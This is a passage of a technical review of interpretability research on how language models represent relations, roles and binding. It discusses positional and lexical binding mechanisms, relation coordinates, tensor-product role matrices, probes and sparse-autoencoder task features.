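The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select, and each square bracket is 1 if the equality inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each select exactly one group. The positional mechanism spreads its weight over neighbouring groups in a bell curve, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. For Gemma 2 2B on one task, the resulting probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact positional lookup scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by treating all groups as equally likely.

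None of these mechanisms is specific to "loves". The lexical one is closest to a relation operator because it maps Ann to ale, but that connection exists only in this text.

### Several relations in one text

When a text states more than one relation for each person, a marker for the person doesn't distinguish between those relations. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied passages in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Austin and Berlin are both linked to Jose, so the model must also keep track of which city he was born in and which he lives in.

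In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, researchers found that the vector for each city contains two numbers. One indicates which person the city belongs to and the other indicates which relation, both counted in order of introduction. For example, Austin is at (2, 1) and Berlin is at (2, 2). A linear regression could recover both numbers almost perfectly from two to five directions in a middle layer.

The questions gave one example of the relation, "Sean to Perm", without naming it, and asked for the corresponding answer for Jose, which is Berlin. Shifting the relation number at the example by one step lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing the vectors along these directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

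Here the model represents a relation as a coordinate, which a feature list could record. Relations with similar meanings had similar coordinates, so the coordinate isn't purely a count. The model combines Jose's number with the relation's number and finds the city with the same pair, so the relation isn't a matrix that turns Jose into Berlin. The passages were synthetic, and Dai and colleagues didn't investigate how the model assigns the numbers.

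### Who did what

The markers and coordinates link words that belong together, but "the dog bit the man" also requires a direction. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether models represent such sentences as tensor products. They generated sentences like "the actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations and 5 verbs, and approximated the model's vector at the full stop. Written with role matrices, their approximation is

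$$h \approx M_{\text{subj}} f_{\text{actor}} + M_{\text{verb}} f_{\text{see}} + M_{\text{obj}} f_{\text{chef}} + b.$$

The approximation explained over 60% of the variance in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and over 90% in three sentence-embedding models. The researchers also tested small recurrent networks they had trained to copy or reverse sequences of numbers. When they replaced a network's real vector with the approximation, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time.

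The obvious alternative to operators is a feature list with separate entries for "actor as subject" and "actor as object". Zhang and McCoy argue that natural language would need an unmanageable number of such entries, and that the list wouldn't show how they are related. That is a good argument for needing fewer entries, but the fit of the matrices doesn't show that operators describe the representations better than a list does. If the vectors $f$ for the 77 occupations are linearly independent, $M_{\text{subj}}$ can map them to any set of vectors, and so can $M_{\text{obj}}$. The matrices would then fit exactly as well as 159 unrelated vectors, one for each occupation in each role and one for each verb. A stricter test would fit the matrices without some occupations in the object role, then predict the vectors for those occupations as objects. The sentences also all had the same form, so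 the matrices could represent positions instead of roles.

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) separated role from position by using active, passive and other constructions. They tested Qwen3.6 27B and two Gemma 3 models. A linear probe on the residual stream identified an entity's role almost perfectly, even for word pairs that weren't in its training data. This is much stronger evidence of role information than Denning and colleagues found in smaller, older models. The two studies also used different probes, so it isn't clear whether the models or the probes account for the difference.

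They then ran the probe on a kind of feature list, which describes a vector by the vocabulary words whose directions are most active in it. Wes Gurnee and others introduced this method in 2026, and Rohweder and colleagues adapted it for their entity lens. The probe identified roles less well from the part of the vector that the list describes than from a random subspace of the same size. A reader of the list could therefore fail to distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model, although the model represents the difference.

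This is the most direct evidence that a feature list can leave out roles, but the list consists of directions for vocabulary words, which account for only about 6–7% of the variance in the model's vectors. A sparse autoencoder might well have a feature for "the one who acts", since a linear probe can identify the role.

Dawlah and colleagues also tested whether these directions control roles. One of their methods for finding a role direction, which is close to the LRE, averages the gradient of the difference between two answers' scores, such as "the doctor" and "the nurse" after a question about who treated someone. Pushing the vector along the role directions shifted the answers in two of the three models. To affect binding, however, a push must change the gap between sentences in which the doctor gives treatment and those in which the doctor receives it, rather than favour "the doctor"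 equally in every sentence. The pushes changed that gap no more than control pushes did. A direction can therefore influence a model's answers about a relation without being part of how the model represents it.

### Relations the model has not met before

Suppose a text states that Ann is the zorb of Tim and Lea is the zorb of Max. A reader can name the zorb of Max without knowing what a zorb is. A feature list for "zorb" contains little beyond its spelling and grammar. LREs don't help either, because an LRE approximates a computation that the model already performs on stored knowledge. Shared markers could be enough, since they don't depend on the relation's meaning. The relation numbers that Dai and colleagues found could also extend to invented relations, but their passages used familiar ones.

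A prompt can also introduce a relation through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". If the model has already learned antonyms, it only has to select the right operation, which a function vector can do. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether such selectors appear among the features of a sparse autoencoder.

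Running a task vector through the autoencoder directly gave a cluttered list of more than ten features, most of them irrelevant. So they adjusted the features' strengths $\theta$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \|\theta\|_1.$$

The first term is the model's error on the task when the rebuilt vector replaces the original, and the second penalizes active features. In several Gemma models, this method removed 50–80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect on the task.

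In Gemma 1 2B, many of the remaining features had a clear interpretation. An antonym feature activates on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym. In prompts with examples, about 90% of these features' total activation was on the arrows, where the model has to produce an answer. Most improved performance on only one task or a few similar ones. Translation tasks shared a general feature and needed a second to specify the language.

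The researchers also found features that detect a completed example of a task, with 97% of their activation on the answers. Removing these detecting features while holding the attention weights fixed made the corresponding selecting features much less active for most tasks. This suggests that the examples activate detecting features, which then activate a selecting feature at the next arrow.

So a feature list can contain an entry for "give the antonym". This weakens the claim that a list of features can't include relations, although the entry doesn't contain the word pairs and depends on later layers to find the right antonym. The optimization also selects for features that can trigger a task, whether or not the model normally uses them for it. The activations on ordinary text and the removal experiment are better evidence that the model normally uses these features for the task.

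Forming the selector may itself depend on comparing vectors. In their study of how examples add up to a function vector, Wang and colleagues let information pass between the examples through only one part of the attention mechanism at a time. The part that determines where the heads attend gave the most consistent improvement, while the effect of the content they retrieve varied more.

Selection can't be enough for a relation the model has never learned in any form. The closest evidence comes from Christ and colleagues' network, which produced accurate operators for unseen additions and subtractions, but for unseen factual relations only when they closely resembled ones it had seen.

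### A missing kind of object

These results are compatible with several views of what an operator is. The most ambitious is that operators are a kind of object that feature descriptions leave out. Zhang and McCoy hold a version of this view, proposing that hidden states consist of fillers bound to roles and are not sums of concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas more cautiously leave open which mechanism networks use.

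Their strongest argument concerns duplicate features. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token, so that

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}.$$

If the original vectors have $m$ features $v_1, \dots, v_m$, a sparse autoencoder will probably find $2m$ features in the new vectors, because each $v_k$ now also occurs as $Av_k$. A list would present these as unrelated entries, even though $A$ maps each $v_k$ to its counterpart $Av_k$.

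The pairing matters for changing the model's behaviour. In an example that Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge is hypothetical, $v$ means "toxic". A probe trained on the new vectors might learn $v + Av$, which detects toxic content in either the current or the previous token. The model's next word might depend much more on the current token, so a good edit would have to remove different amounts of $v$ and $Av$. Knowing $A$ makes it possible to separate $v$ from $Av$.

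The main objection is that the best causal evidence on binding involves no matrix for any relation or role. Feng and Steinhardt changed the model's answers by adding vectors, and Dai and colleagues did so by shifting coordinates. A defender can reply that a marker has no effect unless a later step compares it with another marker, and that this comparison is an operator. But then feature lists would lack a general matching operation, not a separate operator for every relation.

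### Pairs of features with weights

Operators might instead reduce to features and the connections between them. Each read-write pair in a matrix would then detect one feature and write another, and the pair's strength would be the weight of the connection. Such a description could look like the circuits of Kharlapenko and colleagues, which consist of features and their effects on one another. Circuits with 500 nodes preserved on average about 60% of the model's performance on a task.

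For a matrix, this reduction is a mathematical identity. But it uses the weights that connect features, and the feature list contains only active features and their strengths, so the list alone was incomplete. The choice of pairs can also be arbitrary, as the earlier example with France and Spain showed. The pairs are only a way of writing the matrix down unless they correspond to features that the model uses separately.

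A list of pairs can also obscure a simple rule. The role matrix $A$ turns "dog" into "dog as biter" and "man" into "man as biter". With 1,000 nouns, the reduction gives 1,000 connections of equal weight. The list is accurate, but it doesn't make it obvious that the same matrix would work for a noun that isn't on it.

### A summary of a readout

The most sceptical view is that an estimated operator only summarizes how a model's output depends on one of its vectors. This fits how researchers estimate an LRE, by averaging derivatives of the output. Christ and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that the maps extract coarse properties. Dawlah and colleagues found that a direction can change reports about roles without changing the binding, as a sceptic would expect. The sceptical view is also supported by the fact that OLMo 7B correctly names most stars' constellations without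 having a good map for them.

However, Hernandez and colleagues used inverted maps to change specific answers for subjects that weren't among the examples. The directions in these maps therefore contain information the model uses, even if no single component applies the whole map. The products of relation matrices that Kim and colleagues tested are harder to explain as summaries of a readout, because one matrix had to produce a vector that the next could take as input. But that evidence comes only from small models trained on invented families.

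Duplicate features could be used to test these views against each other. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear map that pairs up many of them. Researchers could fit such a map on some of the pairs and check whether it predicts the rest. If it did, the map would contain a rule that a table of the known pairs does not. Researchers could then change the predicted directions and see whether the model's answers change, which would show whether the model uses those directions.
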